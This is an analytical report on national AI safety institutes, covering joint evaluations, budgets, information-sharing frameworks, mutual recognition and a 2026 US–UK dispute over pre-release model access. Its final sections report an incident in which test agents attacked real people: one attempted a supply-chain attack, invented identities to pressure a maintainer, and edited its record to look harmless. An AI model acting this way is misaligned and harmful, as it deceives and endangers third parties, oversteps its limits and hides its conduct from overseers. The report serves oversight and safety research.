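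Running a model is also different from controlling the means to run it. Masakhane ran its own tests, but Adan and colleagues coded its infrastructure as external because it depended on the companies. In the Network records, by contrast, running a model is enough to qualify. Under the stricter rule, UK AISI would not fully qualify for its pre-release tests either, since it tests unreleased models on the developers' computers and by voluntary agreement. The leaders of the joint exercises had more control because anyone could download most of the models.

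That openness also weakens the finding that Kenya had no documented independence in the multilingual exercise. The study found no sign that Kenya had a right to repeat the test, but Vij and colleagues report that the datasets and scoring measures were released publicly on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source software, and both models were downloadable. Kenya could therefore have repeated the test without anyone's permission if it had the computers and staff time. Its institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but public records show no dedicated computing, which is a real obstacle but a narrower one than a lack of authority.

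The study's evidence on languages is also mixed. Adan and colleagues point out that in the agent exercise the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice had the least control over the scoring. This is consistent with India not being a member and Kenya running no models. But in the multilingual exercise the judge did worst in Japanese, even though Japan was one of the leaders. A more likely cause than lack of control is that judge models are weaker outside English, whoever runs them. Control over the scoring would still help an institute fix the problem once it had found it.

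### Budgets, staff and borrowed tools

UK AISI is by far the best funded of the institutes with published figures. The Star reported in May 2026 that it had £360 million in government funding, which presumably covers several years. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that the government promised another £120 million in October. According to ABC News, the American institute's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British budget. That would mean UK AISI spends roughly £60 million a year, so the new money would cover about two years.

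DSIT, the British technology department, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. Including policy and operations teams, the institute has closer to 200 staff. In July 2026, Ruth Anderson, a junior minister, confirmed that it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly.

The American figure is a ceiling, because Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought this was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. Even if the bill passes,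 Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

The American institute also has a continuity problem. According to ABC News, its director lost his job within days of being hired in April 2026 and his replacement resigned a few months later, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The PAAI framework treats continuity as a condition of independence mainly for evaluators who depend on grant renewals, but a government institute can lack it too.

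Japan AISI, which has a staff of about 30, co-led an exercise, so an institute can take a leading part without resources on the scale of Britain's. The joint reports give only a rough indication of Singapore's resources. Adan and colleagues estimate that it had 12 authors on each of the two later reports, three times Kenya's number.

Shared tools partly make up for a small staff. An institute joining the agent exercise could run tests with Moonshot and Inspect, analyse the results with HiBayES and use CAISI's published code for Cybench, without having written any of them. Singapore also sent out annotation guides with a calculator that computed scores the same way for every language. With such help, a team of four can do useful work, and staff in Kenya and Canada got practice in reading hacking transcripts without having to set up the tests.

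Singapore in turn relied on Kenya to judge answers in Kiswahili. Participants also had some influence on the rules. Their discussions during the multilingual exercise led to a new "not applicable" category for answers that did not fit the scheme, and Australia and France proposed extra measures for the agent exercise.

An institute can rely on open-source software more safely than on free credits because nobody can take back a copy it has already downloaded, but the software still reflects its makers' assumptions.

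### Equal authority or specialisation

Adan and colleagues want participants to have control over priorities, methods, publication and continuity as well as access. In a joint exercise, each participant would lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. Each would get direct access to models and computing, under written terms lasting several years. The judge models would be checked in every language, and participants could publish separately and keep using the data and tools they had helped to build. According to the study, Kenya's part in the agent exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions. It came closest on design, on the fit of the tasks to local risks and on credit for its work.

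The case for specialisation is that few institutes can do everything well and there is little point in all of them trying. In the agent exercise, the institutes divided the analysis of the hacking tests for what Seah and colleagues called "efficient division of resources". Marta Granados Hernández, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, warned that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government developed its own standards. She thought the British institute was currently the best place for an independent review because of its talent, funding and openness about methods. But Herbie Bradley, who helped set up that institute, doubted in the same article that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

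Equal authority could also make the results worse. Suppose the nine participants in the agent exercise had split the 156 tasks on data leakage and fraud equally, and each had used its own scoring rules. Each would have had about 17 tasks. A pass rate of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 12 points on 17 tasks, compared with 4 on the full set, and the different scoring rules would have made the parts hard to combine.

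Institutes can specialise without the same two leading every time. If members choose topics to suit their skills, as Adan, Guest and Araujo advised in a 2024 paper, an institute can lead the work on its own speciality, including the scoring. Kenya could have set the pass rules for its fraud tasks while Singapore kept the common rules for the rest.

The argument for letting more institutes run models is even stronger and doesn't depend on fairness, because a second run can expose a fault in the first, as it did in the Llama trial.

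Repeating part of a test can take few attempts. The main test of data leakage and fraud took about 2,800, because it ran 156 tasks in nine languages on two models. Kenya could have repeated its own ten tasks in English and Kiswahili on both models in 40 attempts. It would have needed access to the closed model. A developer can easily sell that access to any customer once the model is on the market. Before release, the developer decides which governments get access, so the Network's members could not promise each other direct access even if they all agreed on it.

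## Proposals for what institutes should share

An institute without access to an unreleased model could learn about it from another institute that has tested it. The American and British institutes have the most to share, because they see the leading models early and wrote many of the tools that others use. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for them to decide what to share with the rest of the Network.

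### Two questions about each piece of information

Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it. Does it contain proprietary or otherwise sensitive material? If it leaked, could it help somebody build more capable models or harm national security? Each answer can be yes, no or unclear, and the two answers together determine the class:

| Class | Answers | Examples |
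|---|---|---|
| Share with the Network by default | No to both | Standards for evaluation and risk management, software such as Inspect, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of future capabilities, test results shared after a model's release |
| Keep from the Network for now, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | At least one yes | Test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

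A test result can change class over time. Before a system's release, the result could show competitors what the company is about to sell. After release, Thurnherr would let the institute decide whether to share it, based partly on how much detail it contains.

The scheme is simple to use, but it considers the benefit of sharing only at the start. If the answer to either question is yes, the institute withholds the information, however large the benefit of sharing it. An institute would withhold from the Network a warning that could help nine governments prepare for new attacks, just as it would a minor trade secret. Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and wants later work to divide the categories more finely.

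### A script, a set of tasks and a late finding

An institute should share a scoring script that picks the final number out of a model's answer and compares it with the correct one, because the script contains no company secrets and wouldn't help anyone misuse a model. Comparing code of this kind helped the teams in the Llama trial explain Singapore's low first score.

The institute should keep the script separate from the answers. If a test asks open questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure, the marking scheme may list the correct steps, and leaking it would be much like leaking the procedure.

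The institute also has a private set of cyber tasks. If its own staff wrote them, the tasks probably contain no company secrets. A leaked exercise built around a well-known flaw would teach an attacker little, but one built around an unpatched flaw in real software could help with an attack. Thurnherr puts detailed methods, including the tasks, among the information to be shared case by case. The institute could share the ordinary exercises and hold back the dangerous ones.

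Another risk, which the two questions do not cover, is that shared tasks may end up in a model's training data. Even harmless tasks lose their value if this happens, because later models may remember the answers. To avoid this, the institute could run the tasks for its partner and send back the scores and edited transcripts.

If an institute finds a jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards a week before release, it could tell only a trusted ally, because the finding concerns an unreleased product and a leak would give attackers a working method.

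Once a developer releases a model, a jailbreak that an institute has found becomes less commercially sensitive but more dangerous, because anybody can try it. For such findings, whether the developer has fixed the weakness matters more than whether it has released the model. If the developer releases the model without a fix, the institute could warn other governments that the safeguards are weak without describing the attack.

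### The case for sharing

Shared testing could spare companies a lot of repeated work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected developers would not want to set up access differently for each institute, supply the same information repeatedly, or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Anthropic already submits its models to both the American and the British institute before release, and each additional government would mean another request.

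Thurnherr makes a similar argument for consensus. If the institutes share their standards and the evidence behind them, companies can spend more on safety and less on meeting conflicting demands. Common standards might also discourage developers from moving to the country with the weakest rules. The second point is less convincing while testing is voluntary, since a company can refuse a test without moving. It is more convincing where the law requires safety work, as in the European Union.

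Thurnherr also expects openness to build trust. It could show that the American and British institutes take their responsibility seriously, which might make other governments more willing to cooperate in a crisis. But the safest things to share reveal the least. For example, a government can publish its testing software without disclosing whether it has found anything alarming. Thurnherr thinks that detailed test results would "undoubtedly" increase trust, but the framework makes these harder to share.

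The joint exercises give more support to the argument about capacity. Thurnherr expects institutes with early access to methods and software to avoid duplicating work and contribute more to shared goals, and smaller institutes did rely on Inspect and Moonshot in those exercises. But Thurnherr also lists the time spent preparing information for others as a possible drawback.

### What could go wrong

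The American and British institutes depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. A company that feared its secrets would reach ten governments might tell the institutes less, and an institute can't ask for information it doesn't know exists. Thurnherr expects this concern to weaken if institutes gain the power to demand information.

Some companies want more sharing, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, from June 2026, calls for "trusted channels for sharing risk findings" between countries. An institute could list in its access agreement what it may share, with whom and when. But if every disclosure required the company's consent, the company could block the findings that other governments most needed.

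A document is more likely to leak when more institutes hold it. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent with two institutes and 18 per cent with ten. Thurnherr points out that even a method designed for safety can be dangerous, because attackers can use the same prompts that testers use to draw out a harmful ability. A rival could also learn from test results which lines of research are promising.

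Secrecy also creates security risks, because a government can't prepare for an attack it doesn't know is possible. Institutes can reduce the conflict between secrecy and preparation by sharing less detail. A partner's cyber agency may only need to know what kind of attack has become easier, not the prompts testers used to show it.

The danger of uniform methods is harder to manage. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplication so thoroughly that nobody checks a shared method. If two institutes each have a test that misses a dangerous ability 20 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time when the tests fail for unrelated reasons, but close to 20 per cent of the time when one institute has copied the other's test. Thurnherr also warns that a strategy may be harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

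Results are harder to compare when institutes use different methods, so institutes should not work entirely independently. Definitions, reporting rules and software that others can inspect are the best things to share. Institutes have more reason to keep their test questions and elicitation methods different, because a shared blind spot would do the most damage there.

### Canada's case for openness

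As of February 2026, the Network's members had not settled what to share. On 8 July, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argued that evaluators should be as open as possible by default and withhold details only for specific reasons.

At a minimum, an evaluator would explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The amount of further detail would depend on how much harm the system could do. Some material would stay private, such as questions about weapons, jailbreak methods that could help attackers, and test questions that might end up in training data.

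Institutes can keep test questions private and still publish information about them. The Canadian institute proposes that evaluators describe how they created and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with invented examples. By that standard, UK AISI could have published much more about its 2024 biology tests than a sentence saying the findings would stay private, even without releasing any scores.

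The institute also distinguishes between three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, including other governments' institutes, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

Both proposals let institutes keep some information secret, but they differ on whether sharing or withholding needs justification. Thurnherr would share by default only when both risks are clearly absent, and would decide case by case when in doubt. In the Canadian paper, the evaluator needs a reason to withhold information. The two also differ on how far to trust the Network. The Canadian institute names the Network's members among those who could securely receive jailbreak methods. Thurnherr would consider sharing such methods case by case at best, and would limit any that concern an unreleased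 model to close allies.

Some of this difference probably comes from whose interests they had in mind. Thurnherr was advising two institutes with privileged access to the leading companies, and gave much attention to keeping those companies' confidence. The Canadian institute was writing for evaluators in general. It gives misuse, safety and the validity of the test as reasons for withholding information, but does not discuss when to share a result from an unreleased model. Thurnherr's scheme is more useful for deciding when to share such a result, while the Canadian paper gives better guidance on what to publish afterwards.

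The Canadian paper also covers contamination, which Thurnherr's two questions leave out. Developers can use a published test to generate similar questions for training, and the institute concluded that evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce this risk substantially. That is hard to reconcile with maximum openness, because outsiders can't fully repeat a test whose questions are mostly secret. Other institutes could repeat it for them if they received the private questions, but sharing those questions would increase the risk of leaks.

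The institute's warning about rigid methods is another argument against uniform testing. If every government uses the same known test, a developer can tune its models to pass it. Changing the test regularly makes this harder but also makes results harder to compare over time. UK AISI faced the same trade-off with its token limit.

### Accepting another government's results

Under *mutual recognition*, governments share test results and accept each other's as evidence, so they don't have to repeat the same tests. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for UK AISI and the European Union's AI Office. It recommended that the two bodies choose one of four levels of engagement for each task: working as one team, coordinating separate work, exchanging information, or staying apart. Mutual recognition was part of the closest level, working as one team.

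They were more cautious about unreleased models. They proposed joint tests only for models already on the market, and proposed that each body work alone where a test needed sensitive information or special access. They cited British "pre-deployment" tests with Japan and Singapore as a precedent for joint testing, but by then the exercises with those countries had used only models that were already public.

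OpenAI's June 2026 article suggests that a network of national institutions could "recognize trusted evidence", and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes common standards so that audits of a developer's compliance would work across jurisdictions. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues for making it obvious to companies that they should prepare one set of safety documents that regulators outside Europe could also interpret and accept. These proposals concern different kinds of evidence, and a company's own report is less independent than another government's test.

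*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes the most gradual plan. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published the paper in November, and researchers from China and the University of Cambridge led the work. The plan starts with exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only then would institutes "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Recognition comes later in the plan because the same model can get different verdicts if testers classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and attacks. The Network has begun the first step with its joint exercises and written guide, but its members have not published an agreement to accept each other's results.

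### What recognition would save

Suppose five governments each want to test a model's biology skills, cyber skills, autonomy and safeguards. If they work separately, they will run 20 tests. If one government runs each test and a second repeats it, they need only eight, and every result gets an independent check. The company would answer fewer requests, and each institute could concentrate on what it does best.

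Standardised tests could save money even if countries' testing laws differ. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 guest article on an OECD website, notes that some countries may require a test while others leave it voluntary. A company could use the same evidence in both. The article also recommends some adaptation to local languages and uses, which limits the saving. For example, South Korea would learn little from a British test of safeguards in English about how well they work in Korean.

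Governments with small institutes could gain the most from sharing, since they would get evidence about models they cannot test themselves. This evidence would be especially valuable before release, when the developer decides who gets access. But Thurnherr's framework would keep pre-release results from most of the Network. An institute without access to the evidence would have to trust the tester a great deal to accept its conclusion.

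### What recognition would require

A government that accepts a score needs to know how the tester obtained it. OpenAI's list of what an evaluation should disclose is a reasonable starting point. It covers the system tested, the tools and software around it, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. Leaving out one of these can be misleading. For example, the token limit affected UK AISI's hacking results.

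Thurnherr, Uuk and their co-authors would let each side accept the other's measurements while setting its own risk thresholds. If a British test found that a jailbreak worked in 30 per cent of attempts, the AI Office could accept the figure and decide for itself whether that was tolerable.

This is more delicate because UK AISI tests models by voluntary agreement, whereas the AI Office is a regulator that can investigate breaches of the law. A company might be less open with UK AISI if the AI Office could use the results as evidence against it. Any agreement on recognition would have to settle whether the AI Office could do so.

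The tested version must also be close enough to the one people use, and the o1 test was weak in this respect. The World Internet Conference recommends reviewing major updates and testing again after a developer fixes a problem. Deciding what counts as a major update is difficult because a company can change a product's filters or instructions without changing the model. Such a change might invalidate a result about the model's safeguards but not one about its hacking ability.

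Governments also have to trust that the tester is competent and independent, and there may be few testers that are both. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. A tester may also have a motive to be lenient with a company from its own country, or with one whose goodwill it needs to get access.

It would help if a partner institute regraded a sample of the tester's transcripts. If the tester had graded 100 transcripts and got 10 wrong, a partner that regraded 20 at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors, and it wouldn't need access to the model. This check would not reveal weak elicitation or a badly chosen test, so the partner would still need to run some tests of its own.

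Keeping its own ability to test models also protects a government if the arrangement breaks down. The American institute paused publication of its model reviews in June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that a US directive the same month barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models for almost three weeks. An institute that had given up its own testing to rely on American results could not have replaced them quickly.

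## British access to unreleased American models, 2025 to 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October it had reportedly dropped the request. UK AISI had tested unreleased American models since 2024, but only because the developers chose to provide them. The dispute showed that this arrangement did little to guarantee access, and it overlapped with a security problem in UK AISI's tests.

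### From joint reports to separate partnerships

After the o1 report of December 2024, the American and British institutes both kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025 UK AISI described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with the two companies to make their models more secure. That November it published tests of whether three Claude models act against the intentions of the people using them. One was a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, so Anthropic was still providing early access a year after the Sonnet test.

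UK AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities, test safeguards and study how society can withstand the effects of AI. UK AISI's summaries of these two agreements do not mention unreleased models, so they are weak evidence of early access. Its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes no agreement with xAI.

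In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, where an agent must work through a whole network. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations.

Such results make the order in which governments get access more important. The earlier a government gets a capable hacking model, the more time it has to find weaknesses in its own systems with the model and repair them before attackers have anything similar.

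The first serious interruption came in June. According to the University of Surrey, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning and did not regain it until the department lifted the controls on 1 July.

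### The request to hold models back

In September Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to UK AISI. The company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to include more domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised the report and the reactions to it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, although NIST describes its own institute as industry's main contact in the American government for testing.

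A senior American official told Politico that the White House was making the request because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, and "because they're American companies". The official said this had been White House policy "with every new frontier model".

President Trump had made the point about nationality more strongly, saying that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). This differs from the security argument, which would allow British access once American systems had been repaired. If foreign testing is interference, there is no obvious date on which it becomes acceptable.

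The official's claim of a settled policy is hard to check. On 28 September, four days after Politico's story, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), about an OpenAI model it had tested before public release. The test is consistent with the claim if American officials had tested the model first, or if UK AISI tested it before the request, but British testers had clearly not been denied access to every new model.

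Britain's public response was restrained. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story appeared. In a speech there the same day, he committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems.

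### What the reports rest on

Much of this story comes from unnamed sources. Politico relied on a senior administration official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story published in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, which makes it considerably stronger because the two governments had different interests in the matter.

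The evidence for the reversal is weaker. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

| Claim | Who supports it |
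|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI | UK AISI's director, by name. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to American organisations |
| The White House asked both companies to hold back new models | An unnamed American official, another unnamed person and an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico, which reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed. Anthropic declined to comment |
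| OpenAI held back a model | Press reports imply it. OpenAI declined to comment |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment |

The accounts also differ on how many models UK AISI missed. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched several on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models UK AISI missed and counts them as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that Anthropic had already withheld. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the one well-documented case, and it is unclear whether UK AISI saw the 22 September models before launch.

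The date of the request is uncertain too. Kommersant dates the American decision to the end of September and says Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 afterwards. But Anthropic had already withheld the model when Politico published its story. Either the White House made its request before the press learned of it, or Anthropic first withheld the model for another reason.

### After the reported reversal

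*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which UK AISI published on 1 December, is the best evidence that cooperation resumed. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. UK AISI tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Earlier simulations of this kind typically contained weaknesses for the agent to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none and tried to make the network secure.

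GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

Twelve successes out of twelve would normally rule out a true success rate below about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The mistake matters more than the sample size here, because the model might have succeeded less often if the network had been set up as its designers intended. The result is still important for British defenders, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

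UK AISI ran the test with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers can't do this, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access. That fits the reported reversal. But UK AISI did not say whether it had the model before release, and it published the results afterwards. The paper covers only OpenAI's models, so it is no evidence that Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to the Claude models released in November.

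### A voluntary arrangement

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, but think its approach, built around early access, is under threat.

The American government is in a much stronger position. The press reports say the White House made a request, and none mentions a legal order in September. But with the June licences, the government had already shown that it could cut off foreign users by law. A company that had just had to switch off its best models for every customer had good reason to agree.

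Agreements between the two governments did not prevent the dispute either. UK AISI announced in April 2024 that its memorandum with the American institute included sharing access to models. Governments normally use such memoranda to record intentions, not to create legal duties. The memorandum was also between two institutes, while the 2026 request came from the White House.

The University of Surrey paper recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. To be more useful than the 2024 memorandum, a guarantee would have to settle practical matters, such as giving the British institute access a fixed number of days after the American institute and requiring the United States to explain any delay. Even then, a president determined to withhold a model from Britain could probably find a way to suspend the guarantee.

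Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. This would give companies a legal reason to cooperate but would not remove the American controls. If British law required a developer to submit a model and American law banned sharing it, the developer could obey both by not selling the model in Britain. The British law would then protect the public from an untested model but deny them its benefits, and attackers elsewhere might still get hold of it.

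The British government has not asked for such a power for UK AISI. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that on 11 October, as the reversal became known, ministers were preparing to push for tougher security around AI and for international regulation. But the next day, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. It named the American institute as a partner in its earlier work.

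Prime Minister Andy Burnham went a little further on 30 November. He told a parliamentary committee that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. He presented this as one of four principles for discussion during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The other three were human control, openness about risks, and using AI for good. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

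Experts inside a company could see risks that pre-release tests come too late to catch. UK AISI had warned in October that some risks now appear while developers are still building a model. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, it added that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. But a foreign government's expert in an American laboratory would need at least as much American goodwill as UK AISI needs for its tests, and would see far more of the company's secrets.

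### American review first, or both at once

There is a serious security argument for letting American agencies review a model first. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software will also find them in American government systems, and early access lets the agencies repair those flaws before anyone else learns how to exploit them. Every additional organisation with access increases the chance of a leak, and American officials have little control over security at a British institute.

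The counterargument is that testing a model is different from releasing it, because UK AISI's staff use it for a limited time and have no wish to attack American systems. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, so one more tester would have added little to the risk of a leak. However, those organisations may have been using the model to secure American systems, which was the purpose of the delay.

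A model's American origin is a weaker reason to deny Britain access. The Bletchley statement of 2023 gave each government responsibility for testing models developed in its own country, but it also expected governments to work with like-minded partners. British hospitals and banks face the same dangers from an American model as American ones do, and their government has a duty to protect them.

The main argument for simultaneous testing is that it gives each government more time. Suppose a developer provides a model 30 days before release, the period that the American executive order of June 2026 encourages. If American officials test it first and take 20 days, UK AISI has ten left, which is enough for its automated tests but probably not for the manual work that follows a worrying result. If both start on the first day, each has the full 30. The developer could postpone the release by 20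 days, but a voluntary system gives it little reason to do so.

The British and American institutes notice different problems, and the British one is much better funded. When UK AISI finds a flaw before release, Americans are protected too. Those who want American review to come first could answer that the United States also has the National Security Agency and other bodies with secret knowledge. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

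A short head start for American agencies would meet most of the security concern. They could have a model to themselves for a week before both institutes test it together. Thurnherr's framework would allow this, since it reserves access to unreleased models for trusted allies. But an ally must be able to control the model's actions, and UK AISI failed to do that in July.

### When the agents under test attacked real people

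UK AISI disclosed the failure in its *Incident Report* in August. Staff had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times in total. They left the agents' internet access open and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were common in such tests because real attackers have internet access and may get past the classifiers.

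In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people use. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

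The agent also sent files to real people to get them to run malicious programs. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment. An agent offered in public messages to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. UK AISI found no real-world harm from this, but admitted that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, because some agents built on the work of others, so the runs were not independent, and a single agent took most of the actions during one long effort.

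UK AISI traced the behaviour partly to its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

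The actions began on 25 July but went undetected until an alert about unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had general security monitoring but no live monitoring of the tests.

Another tester had the same problem as UK AISI. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its outside testing partners, had meant to isolate some hacking tests from the internet but had mistakenly left a way out. OpenAI compared these cases with its own incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The record therefore gives no reason to think British tests were unusually dangerous. None of the American officials in the press reports cited the British incident as a reason for the September request.

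### The pause and the changes

After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, it had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. It called this the first phase of the work.

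When the White House made its request, UK AISI had paused its most dangerous cyber tests on all models. With access to Mythos 5.1, it could still have tested safeguards or biology, but it could not have run its full range of cyber tests. The reported reversal came ten days after the announcement that most tests could resume. No published account connects the two, so the timing may be a coincidence.

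Simulation is a safer way to test for the same behaviour. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, it used language models to simulate the whole environment, including the websites and people an agent might contact, so nothing the agent did could reach the real world. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The drawback is that an agent might act differently if it notices that the replies come from another model.

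### What partners would need to know

An American official deciding whether to share an unreleased model would need to know more than that UK AISI had made three improvements. The July incident suggests what to ask:

- **Connections.** Which outside addresses can an agent reach, and who approves exceptions?
- **Safeguards.** Which of the developer's filters has the institute turned off, and for which tests?
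- **Monitoring.** Does anybody watch the test as it runs, and how quickly can they stop it?
- **Shared traces.** Can one agent find accounts or messages that another left behind?
- **Reporting.** How soon will the institute tell the developer and the other government about an incident?

If an agent built on an unreleased American model attacks somebody from a British computer, both governments may have to act within hours, so they need an agreement in advance. The White House's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. A foreign institute testing the same model would need a matching arrangement.

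Secrecy can hinder monitoring. Under the early British arrangement, the companies kept no logs of the tests. If that still applies, a developer may be unable to see that an agent has started to misbehave, leaving the institute to catch it alone. An automatic alarm could help if it alerted the developer to a broken rule but did not reveal the task.

Institutes also have to protect information about themselves. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent in a joint test might learn about a partner's work in the same way.

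Publishing every detail of their defences would have helped attackers, but the two governments could test those defences. Each institute could run a harmless program that tries to contact a forbidden address, then tell the other how long its monitoring took to stop the program. UK AISI has a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a closed environment, but it would not have been enough in July, because UK AISI had already given the agents internet access and so none of them tried to break out.

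An outside review would be more convincing than an institute's own account. UK AISI planned to have METR review the incident independently, and a partner could ask to see METR's findings before sharing another model. Britain could reasonably ask the same of American testers, including the companies' contractors.
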